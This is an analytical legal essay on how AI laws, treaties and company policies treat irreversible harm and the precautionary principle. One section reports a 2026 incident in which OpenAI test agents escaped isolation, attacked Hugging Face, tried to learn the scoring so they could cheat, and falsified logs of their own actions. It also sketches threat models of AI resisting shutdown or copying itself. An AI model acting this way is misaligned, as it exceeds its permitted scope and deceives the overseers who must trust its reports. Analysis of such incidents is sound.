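The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or to children. Gasiola and colleagues note that this law, like the AI Act, refers to the likelihood and severity of risks. Recital 79 of the Digital Services Act suggests that a platform judging severity could consider whether the harm would affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

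Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties, and Recital 79 only gives examples. It still gives irreversibility a clearer role than the code of practice does after risks have been identified, because it treats permanence as part of severity, which platforms must assess. Suppose a video platform has to rank two risks. False rumours about a concert might mislead a million users for a day, and intimate images of a few hundred teenagers might spread to other sites before the platform can delete them. Recital 79 gives the platform a reason to rank the images higher, although they would affect far fewer people.

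### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisors and its advisory group on the ethics of science and technology issued a joint statement on AI. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends letting lower-risk applications progress faster and applying stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards to "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments".

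Because the criteria are joined by "or", a deployment that is hard to reverse would need extra care even if it were neither high-risk nor highly autonomous. Almost nowhere does the AI Act give irreversibility that much weight on its own. Article 60 comes closest, but it covers only tests.

The advisers also refer to deployments that are difficult to reverse, rather than damage. A tax office that replaces its caseworkers with an AI system may find five years later that nobody knows how to do the work by hand. The office can't easily go back, even if the system has harmed no one. Such a deployment resembles the "irretrievable commitments" that US agencies must disclose before they approve major projects. The focus on deployments also fits the advisers' wider concern that people and institutions are becoming more dependent on AI.

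The statement is non-binding advice, and its reliance on human oversight has a weakness. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a Texas non-profit, illustrates this with an invented example. A housing clerk has forty minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or twelve seconds for each. She may change any placement, but she can't see what the ranking left out. Her power to reverse a decision does little for an applicant if the clerk has no way of noticing the mistake.

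### Precaution or compromise?

Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act follows the precautionary principle. Gasiola and colleagues see the Act as a balance between risks and benefits. In their view, lawmakers weighed the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of each kind of system, then weighed the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, even though the intrusion is just as great. Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach to measuring risk. This approach would favour action against rare but permanent harms only if assessors counted permanence as part of severity.

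*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) traces the idea of a balance to a 2020 Commission white paper, which opened with AI's benefits for medicine, farming and productivity before turning to its risks. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution, which the paper associates with "serious or irreparable harm", and the aim of sparing low-risk AI unnecessary burdens.

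Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned about over-regulation. Ebers supports regulating AI according to its risks but argues that important provisions of the Act are not based on risk. Ebers also thinks the Act contains the tools to correct this.

In *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, Gulotta (2026) argues for more precaution, saying that the EU assumes it must encourage AI in every area of life and that the Act relies too heavily on companies to assess themselves. But Gulotta sees a promising sign in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned uses. The Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". To interpret those words, the Commission cited Article 191(2), the treaty clause that applies precaution to environmental policy, and concluded that an assessment should cover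 indirect and systemic harms as well as immediate ones.

Whether the ban applies can also depend partly on how long an injury lasts, a factor that appears in the guidelines but not in the Act. The guidelines treat bruises and temporary discomfort as minor because they have no "significant or lasting consequences". Gulotta objects to this threshold and would count any physical or psychological harm as significant.

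Part of the disagreement is about what precaution means. Gulotta writes that it may sometimes require people not to use a technology until scientists are certain it can be used safely. That is much stronger than the Rio Declaration or the guidance of 2000, in which the Commission told officials to compare costs and benefits. A law that balances risks against benefits can be precautionary in the Commission's sense but not in Gulotta's.

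When evidence is incomplete, the EU's rules tend to favour the seller of an application not listed as high-risk in Annex III and to count against the developer of an advanced model, whether the possible harm is permanent or temporary. The Commission can add a use to Annex III without proof of harm, since it may consider documented allegations that raise significant concerns. But it must find that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and until it does, companies can sell the system without meeting the high-risk requirements. The code of practice puts more of the burden on the developer, which must find its model's risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, before it goes ahead.

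## Irreversibility in other AI laws, treaties and company policies

Canada's federal government began using reversibility to grade automated systems in 2019, five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Other governments and companies have since used it to decide when a person must make the final decision, how to assess a system's effects, or which dangers to test for. Laws in California and New York don't use reversibility and instead measure harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage.

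### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that federal departments use to make, or help make, decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests, such as decisions on benefit claims and permits. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 text.

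| Level | Typical impact | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Notice to the public | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | None |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | The department's most senior official |
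| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring a notice even at Level I and letting staff override the system at every level, but kept the scale of reversibility.

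The size and permanence of impacts rise together across the levels, but the questionnaire covers them separately. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has one question on whether a decision's impacts are reversible, with four answers from "reversible" to "irreversible", and another on how long they could last. Other questions cover the size of the impact on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems. Few courts applying the precautionary principle have separated permanence from seriousness so clearly.

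The separate question has little effect on the overall score, however. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide updated in May 2026, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage they score sets the system's level. Level II starts at 26%, Level III at 51% and Level IV at 76%. The impact questions together are worth 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system whose errors did the worst possible damage, all of it permanent, would therefore reach only Level II if it scored no other points, and a person would not have to make the final decision. Real systems also get points for their data and design, but a system with the maximum impact score would need about 35 of these to reach Level III.

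A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation and other protective measures gets 15% deducted from the system's score, which can move the system from Level III to Level II. Only some of these measures make mistakes easier to reverse. An appeals process does, for example, but a privacy review does not.

Under the guide, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which is the opposite of a precautionary approach. If officials can't tell whether wrongly refusing a permit would permanently ruin a business, they must presumably answer "reversible".

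An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page presented reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The 2026 version describes the scoring more accurately because it also lists the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data.

### When a person must decide

In Canada, irreversibility contributes to a score that determines whether a person must make the decision. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, links irreversibility directly to human decision-making in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021. Under paragraph 26, a person should have the final say when a decision's effects are understood to be permanent or "difficult to reverse", or when the decision could be a matter of life and death.

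The harm need not be serious. For example, if a land registry uses software to cancel old property claims, and a cancelled claim is hard to restore once someone has built on the land, an official should make the final decision even if the plot is worth little. The words "difficult to reverse" also cover harm that people could undo with enough effort, which avoids the dispute between the strict and practical readings of "irreversible".

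Paragraph 26 covers a broad range of decisions but requires little. A government that follows it may still use the software, provided a person makes the final decision, and the Recommendation is not binding. The paragraph also offers little help when the effects are uncertain, because it applies only when people already understand that a decision's impact would be hard to reverse, whereas Principle 15 is about damage that scientists can't yet confirm.

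Brazil's AI bill would make almost the same rule binding law. A commission of jurists drafted the bill, no. 2338, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023. The original text requires significant human involvement and a final human decision when an AI system's output has an irreversible or hard-to-reverse impact, or could endanger someone's life or physical integrity. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

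### Assessing the impact

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the effects are. The treaty does not mention irreversibility, so a government could comply without considering it separately.

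Governments can carry out such assessments with HUDERIA, an optional Council of Europe method for evaluating AI systems from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors judge the severity of a possible harm by its scale, scope and reversibility, and consider its probability separately.

A city might use the method to assess software that ranks families for visits by social workers. Scale is how badly a wrong ranking would hurt a family, and scope is how many families it would affect. Reversibility is whether the city could undo the harm. An unnecessary visit is unpleasant but soon over. If officials relied on a wrong ranking to take a baby into care, returning the child two years later would not restore what the family had lost. The irreversibility of that harm would count towards a higher severity rating, but the method does not require harm to be permanent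 to justify action.

The Brazilian bill gives irreversibility more weight than the EU's AI Act does. Under the bill's original text, the regulator could add a new use of AI to the high-risk list if it met any one of several criteria, including that the harm might be irreversible or hard to reverse. Under the AI Act, the Commission can't add a use on that ground alone.

Another clause of the original bill requires a company assessing a system that could have irreversible or hard-to-reverse impacts to also consider early, incomplete or speculative evidence. The drafters expressly based this duty on the precautionary principle. The clause accepts weaker evidence for permanent harm, which courts have rarely done, and even includes evidence that the EU courts might dismiss as conjecture. But those courts were reviewing bans and other restrictions, while the Brazilian clause only requires a company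 to consider the evidence. Accepting weak evidence is easier to justify for a duty to investigate, since a false alarm leads to some unnecessary research rather than the loss of a product.

### What OpenAI chose to track

Companies have also considered whether harm would be permanent when deciding which dangers to prepare for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

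OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of that version, lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm meets the last criterion if people would feel it at once or there would be no feasible way to remedy it. A cyberattack that stopped card payments across a continent could therefore qualify even if engineers restored the system within a week.

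This criterion may explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of how people used its released models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the policy covers only risks that meet all five criteria. The only technical reason he could find for leaving persuasion out was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and he feared that the company would put off dealing with some dangers until it was too late.

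That explanation is an inference, and it holds only if the harm from persuasion can be remedied. OpenAI could argue that false beliefs spread slowly enough for journalists and rival campaigns to correct them. But if a model swung a national election, nobody could undo four years of the winner's decisions. OpenAI can choose either description when it applies the criterion.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to reconcile with precaution. It is practical, since a company can't set a testing threshold for something it can't test. But a danger may be hard to measure because the science is incomplete. OpenAI's framework has a separate list of research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI can therefore still study such a danger, but the framework does not require the same tests and safeguards for it.

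OpenAI may still release a model that poses a risk it tracks. According to Fortune, the company had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Under the 2025 policy, it could release a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released something similar. This exception has some logic if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, because withholding a model prevents less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But the exception also lets the least careful company influence what the others do.

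In May 2026 OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's code of practice. This document sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. Under the EU code, a developer must assess manipulation whether or not the damage would be sudden or permanent. A legal duty therefore led OpenAI to cover again much of what it had removed from its own list.

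Two other developers have defined the dangers of AI without requiring the harm to be permanent. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, described catastrophic risk by its size, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company added no safeguards.

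### Deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

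New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's definition depended on whether the damage was reversible. Three federal bills proposed in late 2026, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, had not become law by early December.

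A threshold based on the size of the harm is easier to apply than one based on its permanence, because investigators can count the dead and estimate the cost of a ruined factory without deciding how much effort makes a repair "extraordinary". The two approaches overlap because deaths, which count toward the size of the harm, are also permanent.

A permanent loss can fall below the $1 billion threshold if its monetary value is small. If an AI agent erased the only recordings of a language that nobody speaks any more, the loss would be permanent on any reading, but would probably be valued at far less than $1 billion. A fire that destroyed $2 billion worth of warehouses would exceed the threshold even if the owners rebuilt them within a year. The words "a single incident" also exclude damage that builds up gradually across many events, whether or not it is permanent.

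California's law requires a developer to report the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, while the EU's code requires a report within five days even if nobody has been hurt. By the time an injury occurs, the copies may have spread too widely for anyone to recover them.

### Environmental law or human rights practice?

Brazil's bill has the clearest link to environmental law. Its clause on speculative evidence refers to the precautionary principle and combines the two elements of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, irreversible harm and incomplete science. Unlike Principle 15, the clause protects people and provides for an assessment rather than protective measures.

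HUDERIA comes from human rights practice. Its criteria of scale, scope and reversibility closely match the scale, scope and "irremediable character" that companies use to judge severity under the UN Guiding Principles.

UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (May 2020) required an AI method to be proportionate and suited to its context, but its section on proportionality did not specify when a person must decide. The September draft (UNESCO, 2020) reserved "life and death decisions" for people. It also added the word "precaution", but in a paragraph about protecting the environment.

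Forty-eight member states and two observers then sent comments, according to the final report by UNESCO (2021), and governments negotiated the text in April and June 2021. The words about irreversible impacts were added after the September draft. Global Partners Digital (2021), which campaigned for changes to the drafts, found that human rights were more prominent in the final text than in earlier ones. This does not prove where the phrase came from, but human rights practice is the likelier source, because the negotiators left "precaution" in the environmental paragraph and did not connect irreversibility with scientific uncertainty. The Brazilian rule on human decisions follows UNESCO's wording so closely that its drafters probably borrowed it. The bill therefore seems to draw on both traditions.

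Canada's scale belongs to neither. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it organised the questionnaire around policy, ethics and administrative law, the law on how officials make decisions. Under the directive's definition of procedural fairness, people are owed more of it when a decision matters more to their rights and interests. A permanent loss matters more than a brief one, so it calls for more careful procedure. That reasoning does not depend on a theory of precaution, although the questionnaire also covers damage to ecosystems.

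The origin of OpenAI's criterion is less certain. Mowshowitz traces it to Meta, which had proposed the same requirement earlier. The UN Guiding Principles also use the word "irremediable", but the companies use it for a different purpose. In the Guiding Principles, it helps determine which harms a company should address first, and the company must still address the rest. OpenAI's criteria, however, exclude harms that are both gradual and repairable from its tracked risks.

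## The argument that states are already obliged to regulate AI

Governments adopted the AI laws of the EU, California and New York by choice, and they could repeal them. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They are concerned with one danger, that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has five premises:

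1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
2. It reaches beyond the environment, and covers dangerous technologies.
3. Experts' alarm about AI meets the threshold of "threats of serious or irreversible damage".
4. Once a threat meets that threshold, the principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life turns this obligation into a positive duty to regulate AI, whether a government or a company develops it.

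A positive duty requires a state to protect people, whereas a negative duty only forbids it to harm them.

### Is precaution a general principle of law?

Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute lets the court apply general principles of law. Lawyers traditionally look for these in rules that national legal systems share, such as the rule that nobody may judge their own case. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Judge Cançado Trindade asked whether the article also covers principles that emerge at the international level, and he counted precaution among the principles of international environmental law.

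Druzin and colleagues rely on leading textbooks and on the many treaties that contain a precautionary clause. Other writers support them. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* describes precaution as a new general principle that became established within a decade. Sirinskiene, in *The Status of Precautionary Principle*, finds enough evidence to call precaution a rule of customary law.

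The treaties are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Kanehara (2024), in *Applicability of the Precautionary Principle Reconsidered*, notes that the climate and ozone treaties provide for "precautionary measures", not for the precautionary principle. A government can agree to take such measures against one danger without accepting a general rule about all dangers. In addition, most of the treaties are about the environment. After reviewing them, Druzin and colleagues conclude only that precaution is a general principle of international *environmental* law, which is a narrower claim than their first premise.

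Defenders of the argument can reply that precaution need not be a free-standing rule if judges may use it to interpret the right to life. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ listed precaution among the principles that guide judges in interpreting other rules. But the court was discussing environmental duties, so this reply depends on the second premise.

### Does it reach beyond the environment?

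Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in the international law of precaution, wrote in 2007 that in general international law "the reach of the precautionary principle is restricted to the environment". Druzin and colleagues quote him in a footnote but prefer a leading textbook's view that precaution has support across a broad range of subjects.

In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a longer study, Trouwborst argues that the precautionary principle covers every kind of uncertainty and every part of the world, from groundwater within a single country to outer space. The principle is limited to harm to the environment, whatever the cause. It would therefore apply if an AI system running a chemical plant threatened to poison a river, but not if criminals used AI to design a virus that killed people and left wildlife unharmed.

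Druzin and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that precaution applies beyond environmental law. One is that states already apply it to human health, in treaties on toxic chemicals and biotechnology and in the trade agreement on food safety. EU judges have done the same. But the parties to each treaty agreed to precaution for a particular subject, and the EU's general principles bind only the EU and its members. These examples show that states can extend precaution to new subjects when they want to, but not that it extends to them automatically.

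The argument's other reason for applying the precautionary principle to AI is that the principle has always been about protecting people. Principle 1 of the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 linked the environment to the right to life. This concern for people explains why governments protect rivers and forests, but a rule made to protect people does not cover everything that endangers them. Speed limits, for example, exist to save lives but do not apply to surgery.

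A better defence is that precaution is justified because proof may come too late, and that this reason applies to any grave harm. This is a good argument for extending the principle to AI, but it does not show that states have done so, and Trouwborst's view seems stronger under current law.

### Does experts' alarm amount to a threat?

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also cite public warnings by prominent scientists and a statement on AI risk that Druzin signed. They conclude that "the level of alarm" meets the Rio Declaration's threshold.

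That threshold concerns damage, however, and a survey only measures what researchers believe, so a judge would want to know their reasons. Justice Preston gave the Cheltenham residents' fears little weight because no scientific evidence supported them. AI researchers are far better qualified to judge their subject than the residents were to judge phone antennas, and the World Trade Organization's judges have let governments rely on a minority of respected scientists. But those judges were deciding what governments may do, not what they must do. In the VicForests case over Brown Mountain, the ecologists explained how logging would harm the frogs, rather than just reporting their concern.

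The article does explain how AI might cause a catastrophe. A system with a badly specified goal could resist attempts to switch it off, or copy itself across the internet so that unplugging one machine would not stop it. The article's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists, and repeatedly argue that nobody can rule it out. Preston and the EU judges both rejected that kind of argument as insufficient.

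The evidence in the article might have met ITLOS's low test of "plausible indications", but EU judges would probably have called the risk hypothetical.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

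The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the platform.

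The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week of activity, and used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave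 GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

The July incident is evidence of what agents may do without instructions, and the December test of what newer models can do. A lawyer could not simply assume that both findings apply to the same models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI was running in July, never succeeded against the institute's network.

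Even so, the two findings probably meet every minimum standard of evidence that courts have set for a threat of *serious* harm, at least from cyberattacks. The threat is much more than conjecture, because agents attacked a real organisation, investigators can explain how it happened, and a government laboratory has measured what later models can do. A similar attack on a hospital network could kill patients.

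Neither finding is evidence of *irreversible* harm beyond that. Engineers can rebuild a simulated network. The activity in July died down within days, and the outside researchers studied the agents' conduct, not lasting damage to Hugging Face. The attack's end does not prove that people could have stopped it whenever they chose, since Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many of the agents' runs ended when they did. Evidence of irreversible loss of control would have to show more, such as copies of a model running where nobody could find or delete them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, which is a forecast rather than a finding.

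Principle 15 covers "serious or irreversible damage", so serious harm alone meets its threshold. But the article is about extinction, and its claim that humanity may get only one chance to control AI depends on the damage being irreversible. In 2026, agents evaded their developer's controls and tried to hide what they had done, which makes the early steps towards such a catastrophe less hypothetical. This evidence is much less informative about whether a system could stay beyond human control, or would cause extinction if it did.

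### An obligation to do what?

Druzin and colleagues point out that Principle 15 uses mandatory language, but they acknowledge that some authorities think precaution justifies action without requiring it. *Third Leg of the Tripod* makes a stronger case for an obligation. A rule against postponing a measure makes little sense unless the state ought to take the measure. Nearly all the legal texts that Trouwborst reviewed also use words such as "shall", "must" or "should" instead of "may". On this reading, a state may act against a threat of significant environmental harm, and must act if the harm would also be serious or irreversible.

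The chapter also acknowledges a difficulty with this reading, since the wording of Principle 15 seems to leave states free to delay for social or economic reasons. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, opposes regulating AI for existential risk. He argues that regulation would hold back a technology whose benefits are certain, and that regulators will know more if they wait. If Principle 15 applied to AI, it would rule out the second reason for delay but not the first.

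Even a state that accepts an obligation may ask whether it must assess the danger, cooperate with other states or ban the technology. The rulings in the article support these duties to very different degrees. The MOX order supports a duty to cooperate, and the *Tătar* judgment supports a duty to assess risks and inform the public. Neither court ordered a state to ban a technology because its effects were uncertain.

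Druzin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible adverse effects. This would amount to a ban on the most advanced models, since nobody can yet foresee everything they might do. The suggestion depends on reversing the burden of proof, which they concede does not yet have enough international support.

States have sometimes accepted such a reversal by treaty. Under the 1992 convention for the North-East Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would be harmless. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is weaker. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but leaves the decision to the government.

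### The right to life

The last premise is the most promising, because the right to life binds states whatever the legal status of the precautionary principle. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the main regional human rights treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also regard it as customary law. Its negative obligation restrains only the state and its agents, but it also carries a positive obligation to protect people from others, including companies, and even from natural disasters.

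In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights said that states must have laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, these must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. This is close to a duty to regulate, and it does not depend on the precautionary principle.

But human rights bodies also require a minimum level of evidence. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy and his father, the European Court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Nobody could show such a risk for human extinction, but Druzin and colleagues reply that the test is looser for threats to society at large. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in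 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody has died, and it endorsed a precautionary approach.

The committee's endorsement concerned environmental harm, so the problem of scope arises again. The European cases on dangerous activities mostly involved hazards that were already well understood. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), for example, methane exploded at a rubbish tip beside a slum nearly two years after experts had warned the authorities of the risk. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

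These cases fit the risk of cyberattacks much better than the risk of extinction. After the events of 2026, a government would find it hard to say that attacks by autonomous agents were unforeseeable. Britain would find it hardest, because its own institute produced the December results.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human rights law because it already has courts and committees to hear complaints. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and neither country is subject to the European or Inter-American courts. The duty could still bind both countries as customary law, and each owes it at least to its own population, which a global catastrophe would also harm.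 But individuals would have no international court where they could claim it.

States also have discretion over how to protect life, and some could argue that they already regulate the danger. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules do not address AI as an existential threat. That is now less true, because the EU's code of practice and California's law both cover loss of control over a model. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable.

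### What remains if a premise fails

| If this premise fails | What a lawyer could still argue |
|---|---|
| Precaution is a general principle of international law | Precaution can guide the interpretation of duties that states already have |
| It reaches beyond the environment | It covers AI that threatens the environment, while other rules cover foreseeable harm to people |
| Expert alarm shows a threat of extinction | States must still deal with smaller dangers, such as cyberattacks, for which there is better evidence |
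| The principle obliges states to act | States may restrict AI before anyone has proved harm, within the limits of their trade agreements |
| The right to life requires states to regulate AI | States still owe duties to one another |

One of the duties in the last row comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. If American officials learned that agents on a company's servers in Virginia were attacking hospitals in France, France could invoke this rule to demand that the United States intervene. Governments disagree about whether the rule binds them in cyberspace. It is a rule of prevention, because it applies only to harm that the state knows about.

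Trouwborst (2009) argues in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* that precaution has absorbed prevention within environmental law, making a separate preventive principle superfluous there. If precaution applies only to the environment, prevention still has a separate role in other areas, and it may be a firmer basis than precaution for states' duties to regulate AI.

The second premise is the most likely to fail, and the third is weak when applied to extinction. Even without them, states have a more modest duty under the right to life. They must assess the dangers to life from AI that they can reasonably foresee, which now include attacks by autonomous agents, and must regulate those dangers by means they choose. For extinction, the legal authorities support at most a duty to investigate the risk and share the findings with other states, and even that would require courts to take precaution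 further than they have so far.

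## The objection that precaution counts against every option

A state that accepts a duty to take precautions against AI must still decide which course is the cautious one. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argues that the precautionary principle can't settle this, because regulation and inaction both carry risks, and if the principle forbids risky steps, it forbids both. In a passage quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (2018), he writes that the principle "forbids the very steps that it requires".

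### Risks on every side

The objection applies to strong versions of the principle. In an article published two years before the book, Sunstein read these as requiring regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He assumed that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, so one person's unfounded warning would not be enough. Under these versions, any risk that meets this low threshold creates a presumption in favour of strict controls.

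Drug approval, one of Sunstein's examples, shows how this presumption defeats itself. Suppose a regulator demands ten years of trials before anyone may sell a new heart drug. The trials protect patients from side effects that a shorter study would miss. But if the drug works, some patients it could have saved in the fourth year will die before it is approved. Because both approval and delay might kill people, a regulator that applied the strong principle evenly could choose neither.

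Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. Most people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new product might do and neglect the good it would do. They also dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, and many trust nature more than they should. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applies this explanation to AI and repeats Sunstein's counterexample of tobacco, a natural product that causes cancer. The explanation shows why people might misjudge new technology, but not that any particular fear about AI is wrong.

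Delaying an AI model can cause deaths, just as delaying a drug can. If a model would help chemists find a new antibiotic a year sooner, the deaths caused by delaying the model would be as irreversible as any harm it might do.

### The objection in AI policy

Castro and McLaughlin (2019) give the fullest version of this objection for AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They criticise 11 laws and proposals, from bans on facial recognition to a national safety board for algorithms. They say that banning self-driving cars in the United States would sacrifice up to $900 billion a year in savings from fewer crashes. They propose replacing precaution with an "innovation principle", under which governments would encourage new technology and regulate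 only where the possible harm is more than minor and markets, courts and existing laws probably can't deal with it.

Several of Castro and McLaughlin's examples have little to do with precaution. A taxi association asked New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years because it feared for drivers' jobs, not because scientists were unsure whether the cars were safe. The innovation principle also assumes that the risks of the overwhelming majority of innovations are, in their words, "modest and not irreversible." They accept precaution for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. Their disagreement with supporters of precaution is therefore about whether advanced AI belongs with nuclear power or with delivery robots. On that question they offer little beyond quotations, including a robotics executive's remark that a researcher is as likely to create a murderous AI as someone is to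 build the space station from Lego by accident.

Sunstein's argument also counts against the innovation principle. If every option carries risks, a general presumption in favour of release is no better justified than a general presumption against it.

McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, focuses on the dangers regulation might create. He argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research threaten humanity, so they would hold back harmless work too. A country that restrained its own researchers might also give hostile states an advantage, and an international ban would not help because nobody could verify what laboratories abroad were doing. McGinnis would rather subsidise the development of AI that doesn't threaten humanity, which would also teach people more about the dangers.

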